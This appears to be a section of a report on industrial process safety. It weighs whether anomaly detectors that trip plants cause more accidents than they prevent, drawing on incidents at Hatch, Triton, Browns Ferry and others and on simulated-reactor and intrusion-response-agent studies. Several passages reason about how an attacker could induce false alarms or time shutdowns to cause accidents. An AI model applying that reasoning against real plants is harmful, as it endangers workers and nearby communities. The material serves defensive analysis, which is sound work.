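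Loss of cooling is dangerous when a reaction produces its own heat, because the reaction may continue after the pumps stop. Power failures interrupted cooling more often than any other service, in 23 of the 90 incidents. In a unit making hydrazine hydrate, a short circuit at a cooling pump started a fire that also prevented the backup supply from taking over. The reaction built up pressure and released about 280 kilograms of ammonia. A false trip of the pump could start the same sequence if the backup cooling also failed. Similarly, closing Thomas's steam valve overheats a reactor when the other cooling is inadequate.

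A sudden stop may also leave gas that the plant has to vent or burn. At the steam-cracking site, the flares burned 1,440 tonnes of hydrocarbons over two days. They gave off black smoke because flares need steam to burn cleanly, and the operator's plan for a steam shortage cut their steam first.

Leveson describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, that followed a protective action. The crew was restarting a reactor after a short planned stop to replace its catalyst. When two alarms indicated too much liquid in a vessel, an automatic system shut the gas outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, which unexpected reactions were producing faster and faster. The reactor exploded, and the blast and burning debris hit two people nearby. The alarms were correct and the system worked as designed, but false high-level alarms at that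 moment would presumably have closed the same outlet.

Some materials solidify when a process stops. In an aluminium smelter, the molten contents of the cells freeze if the power stays off for several hours, and molten metal or glass can set in a furnace. This usually ruins equipment and makes the clean-up difficult. The CSB documented a deadlier case in 2001 at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia. After mechanical trouble during a start-up, an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic went into a waste tank. The plastic gave off gas, foamed into the connecting pipes and hardened, blocking the vent. When workers tried to open the tank about 12 hours later, the pressure blew off its cover and killed three of them.

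Solid material also contributed to an explosion that injured 29 people at Kaiser's aluminium plant in Gramercy after a power failure. Slurry had hardened in the relief valves and their pipes during earlier upsets. Workers had also closed off relief valves to stop them leaking, much as a crew might switch off a detector after too many false alarms.

During a restart, people do by hand some tasks that are normally automatic. According to CCPS, they can make mistakes because of vague instructions, little practice, valves left in the wrong position, tiredness and pressure to resume production. At a refrigeration plant that had lost power for more than seven hours, an operator troubleshooting equipment cleared an alarm by hand. This reset the control system, which then had no record that one freezer unit was full of hot gas. The system opened the valves for normal cooling, cold liquid met the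 gas, and the pressure shock burst the pipes. The plant released 14.5 tons of ammonia, and 32 people needed hospital treatment, four of them in intensive care.

Finally, a shutdown may endanger people at another site that depends on the plant's output. The Joint Research Centre found that 34 of the 90 incidents it examined began with the loss of an outside power supply. In one, the public supply failed briefly and a chemical plant's emergency supply failed too. The fans that should have drawn chlorine into a treatment system stopped, and 120 kilograms escaped. The gas drifted to a neighbouring company, and 32 workers there went to hospital for check-ups. An attacker who tripped a power station could cause an accident like this without attacking the chemical plant itself.

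These mechanisms depend on what a plant contains and on whether its backups work. A simulated chemical reactor, discussed in a later section, stayed safe.

### How many trips cancel out a detector's benefit?

A detector that can shut down a plant may prevent some accidents and cause others. It makes the plant safer only if it prevents more harm than it causes, which a calculation with invented figures can illustrate.

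Suppose a plant without a detector would have 0.005 serious accidents a year, or one every 200 years. The detector prevents 40% of them, or 0.002 a year. It also causes ten unneeded trips a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an accident during the restart. The trips add 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 accidents a year. The new total is 0.005 − 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.004, so the detector is still worth having.

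The break-even point is the number of trips at which the added accidents equal the prevented ones:

0.002 accidents prevented a year ÷ 0.0001 accidents per trip = 20 trips a year

With more than 20 unneeded trips a year, the plant would be safer without the detector.

Amoco's figure allows a rough check on the chance of a restart accident. If a restart takes one day and each hour of it is ten times as dangerous as an ordinary hour, it carries as much risk as ten ordinary days. A 1 in 10,000 chance per restart would then mean a 1 in 100,000 chance per ordinary day, or one accident in about 270 years. That is close to the one in 200 years assumed for the plant, so the two inputs are consistent, though a real plant could differ greatly from both.

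An attacker can change the result by adding trips, or by choosing moments when a trip is especially dangerous. The table assumes that a badly timed trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, ten times the ordinary figure:

| Situation | Serious accidents a year |
|---|---|
| No detector | 0.005 |
| Detector with ten ordinary nuisance trips | 0.004 |
| The same, plus ten induced trips at ordinary times | 0.005 |
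| The same ten nuisance trips, plus one badly timed induced trip | 0.005 |
| The same ten nuisance trips, plus ten badly timed induced trips | 0.014 |

One badly timed trip cancels the detector's benefit, as do ten trips at ordinary times. In the last row, the plant has almost three times as many accidents as it would without a detector. In that case, even a crew that understood the risks perfectly would be right to disconnect the detector from the trip system.

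The accidents above suggest that a bad moment for a shutdown might be when another start-up is half finished, the backup generator is out of service, or the only experienced supervisor is away. To exploit such a moment, an attacker would need to know about it, perhaps from maintenance schedules or staff rotas. Choosing when the plant stops gives an attacker less control over the dangers of restarting than over those of stopping, because the crew can usually wait to restart until enough experienced people are present. BP's guidelines recommended this, but the Texas City crew did not do it. Waiting is harder if material is solidifying or another site needs the plant's output.

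The calculation also treats all accidents as equally harmful, but a restart accident may be worse than the accidents the detector prevents. If restart accidents do twice as much harm on average, the break-even point falls from 20 trips to ten, and the ordinary nuisance trips alone cancel the benefit. And it assumes that every ordinary trip carries the same risk, but frequent trips could tire a crew and make each restart more dangerous, or give it practice and make each one safer.

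### Running by hand instead of stopping

A crew that no longer trusts its automatic systems might avoid a shutdown by running the plant manually, but few plants seem sure they could do this for long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, surveyed 696 industrial practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could keep producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partly able to, and 40% did not know.

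The loss in the question is more serious than losing an anomaly detector. A plant that disconnects only its detector still has its normal controls and, if it was built with one, its safety instrumented system. The 48-hour figure matters more when false alarms make a crew suspect that an attacker has reached the controls themselves. If the crew then isolates the control system as a precaution, they must run the process by hand or stop it.

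Security chiefs were more optimistic. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the whole office network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual control. SANS cautions that this group was smaller than the main sample. There is some reason to doubt this expectation, because 34% of respondents had experienced an incident in the past year, and 72% of those incidents involved downtime. The 72% figure does not distinguish between stops that attackers caused and stops that crews ordered.

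Manual operation also depends on a few people. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Yet leaders reported that only 58% of their cyberattack exercises required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to take part.

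## Shutdowns and alarms set off by false signals: the Hatch reactor, the Triton attack and later incidents

False or missing data have shut down working plants, sometimes by accident and at least once because of an intruder. No public account of the events below mentions an anomaly detector that used machine learning. Fixed rules, self-tests or people responded to the data, so these cases show how bad data can affect a plant, but not how easily an attacker could fool a learned model.

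### The Hatch shutdown

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to keep the data on the two systems identical. According to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), the computer restarted after the update and reset the data on the control system as well. Safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and Unit 2 shut down for 48 hours.

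In that version, the shutdown was a pure false alarm, but the plant's notification to the regulator, sent the same afternoon, describes a real loss of water. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that the reactor was at full power when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that boils away as steam. It shut down automatically when the water in the vessel had fallen to about 8 centimetres above the zero mark on the level instruments. The water kept falling, to about 1.5 metres below the mark, and two emergency systems started as it fell and refilled the vessel. The top of the fuel is about 3.8 metres below the mark, so about 2.3 metres of water still covered it at the lowest point.

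The water shortage was therefore real, and the trip was necessary. The notification classifies the event as a "valid" actuation of safety systems. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data misled the ordinary water-supply controls, which then cut off the feedwater, and the safety system responded correctly to the shortage. This is an inference, because on the day of the shutdown the plant was still investigating why the feedwater had failed.

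If this account is right, the Hatch shutdown was worse than a nuisance trip, because false data in the normal controls had disrupted a healthy process. A safety system that required more evidence before tripping would then have increased the danger. An attacker who feeds false data to a detector could cause the same problem if the detector can adjust the controls as well as raise alarms.

The flow in one of the two emergency systems also began to oscillate, and the plant had to switch that system to manual control. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant whom Krebs interviewed, said the plant worked as designed, but that any automatic shutdown tests the safety systems and "there's always that chance that something could go wrong". He put the cost of replacement power at about $1 million a day, or roughly $2 million for this shutdown.

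By June, Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had an explanation. While looking for cyber vulnerabilities, its technicians had found that some business and control computers could exchange data in both directions, but they had not yet fixed this. The engineer who installed the update did not know that restarting one machine would reset the other. Engineers later physically disconnected the affected servers.

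Hatch has also had incorrect water level readings. Georgia Power's *False Low Reactor Water Level Signal Results in Automatic Actuation* (1994) reports one that started safety systems on Unit 2 during a refuelling outage. The reactor was already shut down, so the false signal did not interrupt production.

Nuclear plants may not be unusually prone to such events. Weiss pointed out that the NRC documents every unusual event at a nuclear plant, while other industries do not make theirs public. Weiss expected that other industries had experienced similar events.

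### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tampered with its safety instrumented system. The security firm FireEye, whose Mandiant team responded to the incident, published an analysis that December and named the malware Triton. According to FireEye's account, quoted in CircleID (2017), the intruders gained remote access to the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers, and used Triton to reprogram the controllers. Some then entered a "failed safe state", which automatically shut down the process and led the owner to investigate.

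FireEye traced the shutdown to a self-test in which each controller checks that its redundant processors hold matching copies of the program they run. The copies did not match, so the controllers put the process into its safe state. The self-test had detected a real problem with the program, but the process was running normally, and no sensor had reported a dangerous pressure or temperature. FireEye did not publish how long the shutdown lasted.

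The intruders apparently did not want the shutdown. FireEye judged "with moderate confidence" that they were developing a way to cause physical damage and shut the plant down inadvertently, according to its analysis as quoted by the security news site Security Affairs. FireEye's main reason was that they tried several times to load working logic onto the controllers, when they could have stopped the process by halting a controller or loading deliberately faulty code. It would have been even simpler to shut the plant down from the distributed control system, which runs it in normal operation, before touching the safety system. The security company Tripwire notes that the intruders already had the access to do this.

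FireEye's analysis describes three ways an intruder could use access to a safety system. The first is to reprogram it to trip a process that is running safely, which FireEye calls triggering a false positive. The owner then loses production and has to go through a complicated start-up. The second is to reprogram the system so that it no longer trips when it should, which leaves the plant exposed to the next fault. The third is to do that and also use the normal controls to create the dangerous condition. FireEye listed only financial losses for the false trip, although a restart has dangers of its own.

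The trip that exposed the intruders may not have been the first they caused. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said in a 2019 conference talk that a safety controller had already tripped part of the plant in June 2017, about two months earlier. Those who examined that trip took it for an equipment fault, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. FireEye's first analysis did not cover the June trip, so this account depends on what responders said later. It is believable because failed controllers cause nuisance trips far more often than intruders do, and because nothing like Triton had come to light before. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, a summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, calls Triton the first attack to target safety instrumented systems.

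### Why voting stops accidents but not attackers

Two-out-of-three voting, described earlier, makes an attacker falsify two readings instead of one. It does far more against accidental faults.

Take a channel, meaning one sensor and the electronics that turn its reading into a vote for or against a trip. Suppose each channel gives a spurious vote 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that a repair takes 24 hours. If either of two channels can trip the plant, their rates add up:

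0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 spurious trips a year

With three channels, the first spurious vote comes along 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 times a year. It does nothing unless one of the other two channels also gives a spurious vote before the repair is finished. A day is 1/365 of a year, so the chance of that is 2 × 0.1 ÷ 365, or about 0.00055. The rate of spurious trips is then:

0.3 × 0.00055 = 0.00016 a year

That is one trip in about 6,000 years, some 1,200 times fewer than with one-out-of-two voting.

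| Votes needed for a trip | Spurious trips a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 0.1 | 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Two out of three | 0.00016 | 6,000 years |
| Two out of two | 0.00005 | 18,000 years |

Two-out-of-two voting has the lowest rate, but a single channel that fails to respond would then block a trip the plant needs.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that one spurious vote in a hundred comes from something all three channels share, such as a power supply. Such a fault makes all three vote together, so it trips the plant once in 1,000 years under any voting rule, about six times the rate from independent faults. Making each channel more reliable would hardly help, because the shared cause now produces most of the trips.

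In April 1988, technicians at Unit 1 of the Hatch nuclear plant were refilling a pipe with water. The pipe served a level transmitter that needed correction and two other transmitters, which both falsely detected a low water level, according to a report filed with the NRC. The reactor protection system acted on the false readings, but the reactor was already shut down with its control rods in. At Unit 2, twelve instruments, including four controllers for the water supply, depended on one fuse, according to another report to the NRC. When the fuse failed, the pumps feeding the reactor tripped.

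In August 2006, Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down after both of its recirculation pumps failed. Krebs reported that heavy data traffic on the plant's internal network had locked up the controllers of both pumps. According to The Register (2007), the traffic apparently came from a malfunctioning controller on equipment that works much like a water softener. This equipment was much less important than the pumps but shared a network with them. The traffic contained no false reading of the reactor's condition.

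Two random faults seldom occur within the same 24 hours, but an attacker is a shared cause who can falsify two readings in the same second and choose when to do it. The 6,000-year interval therefore has no bearing on how often an attacker could trip the plant.

Voting still helps if the attacker has to break into each channel separately. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into any one channel, and success with one makes the others no easier, the chance of getting into at least two of the three is 2.8%. If all three have the same password or send their data over the same link, one success is enough, and the chance goes back up to 10%. Separation also doesn't help against an attacker skilled enough to have a 50% chance per channel, because the chance of controlling at least two of the three is then also 50%.

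PACE Today's *How cyber hackers can shut down a process without leaving tracks* describes an invented attack on gas detectors, based on a published flaw in a real product. Plants often install many detectors in one area, and some plants shut down the process automatically if several detectors report gas at once. If the detectors are all the same model with the same flaw, an intruder can make a few neighbouring ones raise an alarm together. An operator would be more likely to believe the leak was real because several detectors had raised the alarm.

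An attacker also doesn't need to falsify readings if they can change the program that counts the sensors' votes, as the Triton intruders could. Even three accurate sensors can't protect a plant if the controller is programmed to ignore them or to trip regardless of their readings. The defence that worked against Triton compared copies of the program and shut down the plant when they differed. An owner who wants to detect this kind of tampering therefore has to accept that the tampering may cause an outage.

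A learned detector that combines all the readings into one decision is a shared element too. Running three copies of the model would protect against a failed computer but not against falsified data, because three identical models would make the same mistake.

### A tank gauge in Canada

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published an alert about several recent incidents, *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*. In one, intruders triggered false alarms at an oil and gas company by manipulating an automated tank gauge, a device that measures how much fuel a storage tank holds.

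The Centre did not identify the intruders in that case, report a shutdown, or describe how staff first explained the alarms. It is also unclear whether the intruders meant to cause alarms, since someone who changes a gauge's values to see what happens will set them off as a side effect. The Centre generally attributes the growing abuse of such devices to hacktivists, people who break into systems to make a political point. They want to attract media attention, discredit organizations and damage Canada's reputation, and may pick a victim only because its equipment can be reached from the internet.

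The same alert describes intrusions at a water facility and a farm. At the water facility, intruders changed pressure values, and the community's service deteriorated. At the farm, they manipulated the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, and conditions could have become unsafe if nobody had noticed in time.

SecurityWeek reports that tank gauges often have severe vulnerabilities and that hackers have targeted them for at least a decade. The Canadian case required none of the expertise behind Triton. It is the closest of these events to an induced false alarm, but it also has the least evidence of harm.

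### A power plant in Britain

A cyberattack in July 2026 had a much clearer effect, keeping a small British power plant offline for four days, according to the Telegraph, which blamed hackers linked to the Iranian regime. Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, reports that the government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk, but did not attribute the incident to anyone.

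It is not known whether a false signal played any part. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said in late August that "nothing has been released about how this happened". *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes him as saying that four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. The intruders may have sent a stop command, damaged software, or alarmed the owner into switching the plant off.

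The length of the outage is hard to interpret for the same reason. Hatch restarted after two days, but its shutdown was an accident caused by its engineers' own update. An owner who suspects an intruder may keep a healthy plant off until someone has checked every computer, so much of the four-day outage could have been a precaution. The lost output was probably modest. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high, and Stan notes that many such plants operate for a few hours a week.

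### Why not stop the plant directly?

The British and Saudi cases both give a reason to doubt that induced false alarms are a serious threat. An attacker who can alter a plant's data may also be able to send it commands, and a stop command is simpler and more reliable than a false alarm. The Triton intruders could have stopped the Saudi plant from its normal controls. An attacker who only wanted an outage would have had no reason to go on to the safety system, let alone study how a detector responds to its inputs.

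Many attackers have less access than the Triton group had. Reaching a safety system can take a long time. At a second site, the group was in the networks for almost a year before it reached the safety workstation, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. The group probably also had unusual resources. CERT-EU's *New TRITON attack* (2019), a memo from the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, reports a belief that Triton's developers had ties to a research institute in Moscow. By contrast, the Canadian intruders needed only a gauge that was exposed to the internet, and at Hatch a computer on the business network was enough to reset data in the control system.

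Hatch is the more useful comparison for a machine-learning detector that reads a copy of the plant's data on an office network. If the detector's alarms lead to a shutdown, an intruder on that network can affect the plant in a way they otherwise couldn't.

But attackers with less access often achieve less. The Canadian false alarms are not known to have stopped anything, while the intruders who changed pressure values at the water facility did affect its customers. If attackers can reach the controls as easily as the gauges, they gain nothing by setting off an alarm instead of using the controls directly. This answer to the objection holds only for plants that protect their controls better than the data their detector reads, and that act on the detector's alarms without an independent check. A plant's owner can check whether both conditions apply, and can change either one.

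A false trip may also give an attacker deniability, since the plant may blame faulty equipment and never look for an intruder. The best evidence is the June trip at the Saudi plant, if Gutmanis's account is right. Browns Ferry also shows how an investigation can stop early. The NRC's staff decided not to treat the failure there as a cybersecurity incident, partly because the system that failed was not a safety system and partly because the plant's operator had concluded that no outside attack was involved. The Electricity Forum's *2006 Shutdown Spurs Call For Investigation of Nuclear Cybersecurity* reports that two members of Congress, Bennie Thompson and James Langevin, objected, arguing that a non-safety system had affected the plant's safety.

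Neither case shows that false alarms are easier to deny than direct attacks. Browns Ferry looked like an equipment fault and probably was one. In Saudi Arabia, the intruders had tampered with the safety controllers themselves, so the June trip was a direct attack mistaken for a fault. That mistake lasted only until the owner investigated the August trip, and the intruders then lost both their access and a tool they had spent a long time building.

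PACE Today's imaginary attacker is more careful, restoring each gas detector's settings before anyone inspects them and waiting two weeks before striking again. But a second alarm for a leak that nobody can find would give a competent engineer reason to suspect the detectors. Deniability would probably last for only one or two shutdowns. It has no value to a hacktivist who wants publicity, and a state may not need it. Britain acknowledged that an attack had stopped its power plant but did not formally blame anyone.

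The remaining argument is that the effects of a direct attack end when the plant restarts, while false alarms can make the crew distrust the detector long afterward. With the invented accident figures used earlier, a year without the detector would cause as much expected harm as one badly timed shutdown, and several years of distrust would cause more.

None of these incidents shows that happening. Hatch's engineers cut the network connection that had caused the trouble and kept the protection system. The Saudi owner looked for the cause of a trip. Both had a specific fault to find. There may be no such fault when a learned detector begins to misfire, and the practitioners whom Fung and colleagues interviewed already struggled to diagnose ordinary alarms. The owners also had little choice but to keep their protection systems, because a nuclear operator is not allowed to run a reactor without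 one and few chemical plants could justify running without one. A learned anomaly detector is usually optional, and a crew that loses patience with it can switch it off.

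## Automatic responses to false alarms: a simulated chemical reactor and a trained defence agent

An automatic response to an alarm can shut a plant down, but it can also replace a suspect reading with an estimate and keep the plant running, or restart a computer that an intruder may have reached. Researchers have tried both of these alternatives on model plants, but they have measured the effect of false alarms only for replaced readings.

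### A reactor that can run on estimates

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) uses a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant that control engineers often use as a test case. Two gases react in a 122-cubic-metre vessel and form a liquid product. A purge valve lets out unreacted gas, which keeps the pressure near 2,700 kilopascals (kPa), roughly 27 times atmospheric pressure. The plant has to shut down at 3,000 kPa because the vessel may explode or suffer damage above that limit. Purging wastes raw material, which gives the owner a reason to run close to the limit.

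The researchers first falsified readings with no detector in place. When they set the pressure reading to its lowest possible value, the controller closed the purge valve to raise the pressure, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours. Falsifying the reading for either the production rate or the share of one gas in the purge never made the plant unsafe.

They then gave each of the three sensors a detector that predicts its reading with a linear model of the plant, taking account of the controller's commands. The researchers derived this model from the simulation's equations, so it is not learned, but they note that most vendors of control systems supply tools for fitting such models to recorded data. The alarm rule works the same way however the prediction is made.

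That rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total of residuals. After each sample k, the detector updates the total S:

S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + |measured − predicted| − b)

The total starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds the threshold. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, which stops ordinary errors from adding up. For the pressure sensor, b was 4.1 kPa, based on 10,000 simulated runs without attacks. If the next four residuals were 3, 10, 6 and 2 kPa, the total after each would be 0, 5.9, 7.8 and 5.7 kPa.

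The textbook version of CUSUM requires a probability distribution for the data during an attack. Cárdenas and colleagues dropped this requirement, because an attacker can send any values they like.

### How long an attacker needs to cause an alarm

Suppose an attacker holds the residual at a constant value d, larger than b. Each sample then adds d − b to the total, so after n samples the total is n(d − b). The alarm sounds after about this many samples:

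n = threshold ÷ (d − b)

The researchers tested two thresholds for the pressure sensor, 10,000 and 1,000. Their reported detection times fit a sampling interval of six minutes, which gives these figures:

| Constant error in the pressure reading | Threshold 10,000 | Threshold 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1 kPa (0.5% of normal pressure) | 1,000 samples, or 100 hours | 100 samples, or 10 hours |
| 104.1 kPa (4%) | 100 samples, or 10 hours | 10 samples, or 1 hour |
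| 1,350 kPa (50%) | 8 samples, or about 45 minutes | 1 sample |

These times are approximate. Real residuals fluctuate, and the controller reacts to a false reading by changing the process, which changes the prediction too.

Raising the threshold works very well against random errors but much less well against someone trying to cause an alarm. In theory, the chance of a random false alarm falls exponentially as the threshold rises, while the time needed to detect an attack grows only in proportion to it, and the simulations showed the same pattern. A tenfold increase in the threshold makes someone who wants to cause an alarm wait only ten times as long or falsify the reading by about ten times as much. In the main test, a threshold of 10,000 produced no random false alarms, but an attacker who could halve the pressure reading would still cause an alarm within an hour.

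A high threshold also delays the response to a real attack. The delay was acceptable in this plant because it took at least ten hours to become unsafe and the detector needed no more than a couple of hours. A process that can become dangerous in minutes would need a lower threshold, and its crew would have to tolerate more false alarms.

Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) adds disturbances, such as sensor drift, to recordings of normal operation and checks whether detectors flag them. The disturbances stay within a declared range for each sensor, but the study does not claim that all of them are physically possible or would affect the process. Such a test counts flagging a harmless disturbance as a success, even though an attacker could use the same disturbance to cause a false alarm in a plant.

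### What a false alarm did to the reactor

In the design by Cárdenas and colleagues, the controller receives the model's estimate instead of a sensor's reading while that sensor's total is above its threshold. The researchers tested this response by setting the pressure reading to half its true value. Without the response, the pressure in the plant reached 3,000 kPa about 13 hours later. With it, the alarm sounded after about 42 minutes and the plant stayed safe.

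They also wanted to know whether the response would be dangerous when nothing was wrong, so they simulated 1,000 runs of 40 hours without an attack. At the high thresholds there were no alarms. They then cut all three thresholds to a tenth and ran the test again:

| Sensor that raised the alarm | False alarms | Average pressure | Highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (high thresholds) | 0 | 2,700 kPa | 2,757 kPa |
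| Production rate | 61 | 2,710 kPa | 2,779 kPa |
| Pressure | 106 | 2,705 kPa | 2,794 kPa |
| Share of one gas in the purge | 53 | 2,706 kPa | 2,776 kPa |

Running on estimates made the pressure less steady, but it peaked only 37 kPa above the highest pressure in normal operation, still 206 kPa below the limit.

Tripping the plant in response to the same alarms would have cost much more. The 1,000 runs add up to 40,000 hours, or about 4.6 years, so the 106 pressure alarms would have caused about 23 unneeded shutdowns a year if each had tripped the plant, and up to 48 if alarms from the other two sensors had done the same. With the invented accident figures used earlier, a detector did more harm than good if it caused more than 20 unneeded trips a year.

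The absence of false alarms at the high thresholds is a good result but not conclusive. If the true rate were two every three years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 4.6 years. The simulated plant was also unusually predictable. Cárdenas and colleagues found that it followed their linear model closely even when disturbed, and they warn that large control systems often lack this resilience.

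### What an attacker could do with the estimates

The 220 alarms in this test were random and occurred while the plant was running normally, when a linear model is most accurate. The test doesn't cover an attacker who causes an alarm while the crew is changing the production rate or starting the plant, when the model's estimates would probably be worse.

The problem could outlast the attack because CUSUM keeps a running total. If an attacker halved the pressure reading for ten samples, or one hour, the total would climb to about 13,460. Once the reading was accurate again, the total could fall by no more than 4.1 per sample, so it would need at least 844 samples, or three and a half days, to get back below 10,000. Under the published rule, the controller would ignore an accurate pressure sensor for all that time unless somebody reset the total.

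During those days the controller could not respond properly to a real rise in pressure that the model failed to predict. A safety instrumented system with its own pressure sensor would still trip the plant at 3,000 kPa. The attacker's false alarm would not stop the plant by itself, but an ordinary disturbance could then cause a real trip.

Automatic responses can also be dangerous when the alarm is correct. *RISK* (2026) describes a framework for stress-testing the automatic recovery of industrial control systems. Among other things, it searches for attacks that push a process into an awkward state and then end when the detector flags them. The recovery logic starts as designed, but from that state it may violate another safety constraint before it finishes. An attacker who understood the recovery logic could trigger detection on purpose to cause such a violation.

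Cárdenas and colleagues intended their response only as a stopgap until a person investigated the alarm, which they believed could take a couple of hours. An investigation that quick would shorten the three and a half days in the example, provided the person noticed that the sensor was working again and trusted it.

### An agent that can reset a running process

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, went further and let trained software interrupt the process. They emulated a plant in which software copies of the machines exchanged real network traffic. The plant had two water tanks, a controller for each, and three supervisory computers, two for the operators' screens and one for engineering work.

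Every 30 seconds the defence agent receives six counts of packets, the small units in which data cross a network, but it never receives the water level. One count covers traffic between the main parts of the network. Three cover traffic between each supervisory computer and the office network, and two cover traffic between each tank's controller and the supervisory network. The agent uses these counts to estimate how far an intruder has got on each computer and whether either tank process is corrupted.

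The defence agent can do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its login credentials and network address, which shuts out an intruder but may also briefly interrupt the process. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent's decision to restart a running process causes an outage at the plant.

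Le and Stadler trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in a simulator and gradually favours those with the lowest total cost. They set the costs as follows:

| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| An intruder has scanned a computer | 0.2 per step |
| An intruder has gained access to a computer | 1.5 per step |
| An intruder has learned from a computer how to control the tanks | 3.5 per step |
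| A tank process is corrupted | 10 per step |
| Reset one computer | 2 |
| Reset one tank process | 3 |
| Reset all three computers and both tank processes | 12 |

The best of the three agents keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them at every step. In the emulation, its costs came close to those of an idealized agent that could see everything the attacker did.

### Why a 30% suspicion is enough for a reset

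The decisions of a trained agent are hard to trace, but Le and Stadler compared their agents with a simpler strategy whose arithmetic is easy to follow. It multiplies the probability of each bad state by the cost of that state, and orders a reset when the result exceeds the cost of resetting. If p is the probability that a tank process is corrupted, the rule is:

10 × p > 3, so p > 0.3

This baseline will therefore reset a tank process as soon as the estimated probability of corruption exceeds 30%. If the estimates are accurate, about seven in ten resets made just above that threshold will interrupt a healthy process.

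With these costs, that policy is sensible and arguably cautious. A corrupted process stays corrupted until someone resets it. If the corruption would otherwise last ten steps (five minutes), it would cost 100, and a reset would be worthwhile at any probability of corruption above 3%. The trained agents minimize the cost of a whole 100-step episode, so they have no fixed 30% threshold and may act sooner or later than the baseline.

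The same rule is more tolerant of intruders on the supervisory computers. If an intruder has certainly entered one of these computers but has not yet used it to study the tanks, the computer scores only 1.5. That is below the cost of a reset, so the baseline does not reset it.

The ratio of the two costs alone determines how readily the baseline interrupts production. If resetting a tank process cost 6 instead of 3, the agent would have to be 60% sure. If it cost 10 or more, the baseline would never reset a process. Le and Stadler set a high cost for corruption to put the safety of the process first. But a reset can also be unsafe, and its cost stays at 3 whatever the tank is doing, which would be hard to justify for a plant that is dangerous to restart.

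### What happens if the attacker wants the reset

Le and Stadler tested their agents against three simulated attackers. One took the shortest route to the tanks, one explored the network first, and one avoided machines that the agent had recently reset. All three aimed to tamper with the tanks, so every reset set them back, and none tried to provoke resets.

An attacker who wants to interrupt production succeeds by provoking a reset. Under the study's scoring, if the attacker provoked a reset of one tank process at every step, the defender's penalty would be 3 per step, compared with 10 for a corrupted tank. If the attacker provoked a full reset at every step, the penalty would be 12, which is higher than for leaving one tank corrupted. The agents had no experience of such an attacker, and the penalty for each reset does not increase when resets are repeated.

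Packet counts look easy to manipulate because they measure only the amount of traffic, not its content. Le and Stadler assume that the attacker already has access to the office network. From there, the attacker could probably raise the supervisory computers' counts by sending them ordinary traffic. Adding traffic between the supervisory network and the tanks' controllers would be harder without first breaking into a supervisory computer. False alarms that reset the operators' screens are therefore probably easier to cause than those that reset a tank.

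An intruder who has broken into a supervisory computer may be able to tamper with the tanks directly, and then has little reason to bother with the agent. An attacker confined to the office network could probably keep the operators from seeing what is happening for a while, but might not be able to stop the water.

Accidental resets are a separate problem, and the study does not give their rate for a plant that nobody is attacking. Every test included an attacker, and the results are totals that combine the harm from intruders with the harm from resets. Each episode represented only 50 minutes of operation, while a real plant may go years without an intruder. At about 1,050,000 steps a year, an agent that needlessly reset a tank process in one step out of 10,000 would cause 105 interruptions a year.

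There is some reason to expect a high rate. Pogorelec points out that the best agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves. It therefore predicts that an attack will progress unless the packet counts provide enough evidence against it. The modelled link between counts and attacks is also rough. Le and Stadler estimated that they would need about 100 million measurements to learn how traffic varies with the full state of the plant and the agent's own actions. They had 40,000, collected over 14 days, so they modelled only how traffic varies with what the attacker is doing.

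Le and Stadler say that their work does not yet consider operational safety, which would limit what an agent may do. They plan to add safety constraints and to test the method on an industrial testbed. The study is good evidence that an agent can slow down an intruder in this small network, but it does not show whether an agent can be trusted with a healthy process.

### Substitution, reset or trip

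Comparing only the consequences of a false alarm would make substitution the obvious choice:

| Response | After a false alarm | After a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reading with an estimate | The plant keeps running, slightly less steadily | Helps if the reading is false; hides the problem from the controller if the reading is true |
| Reset a computer or a process | Operators lose a screen, or production pauses | Removes an intruder from that machine; does not repair a faulty sensor or valve |
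| Trip the plant | Production stops, and the crew has to restart | Usually brings the process to a safe state |

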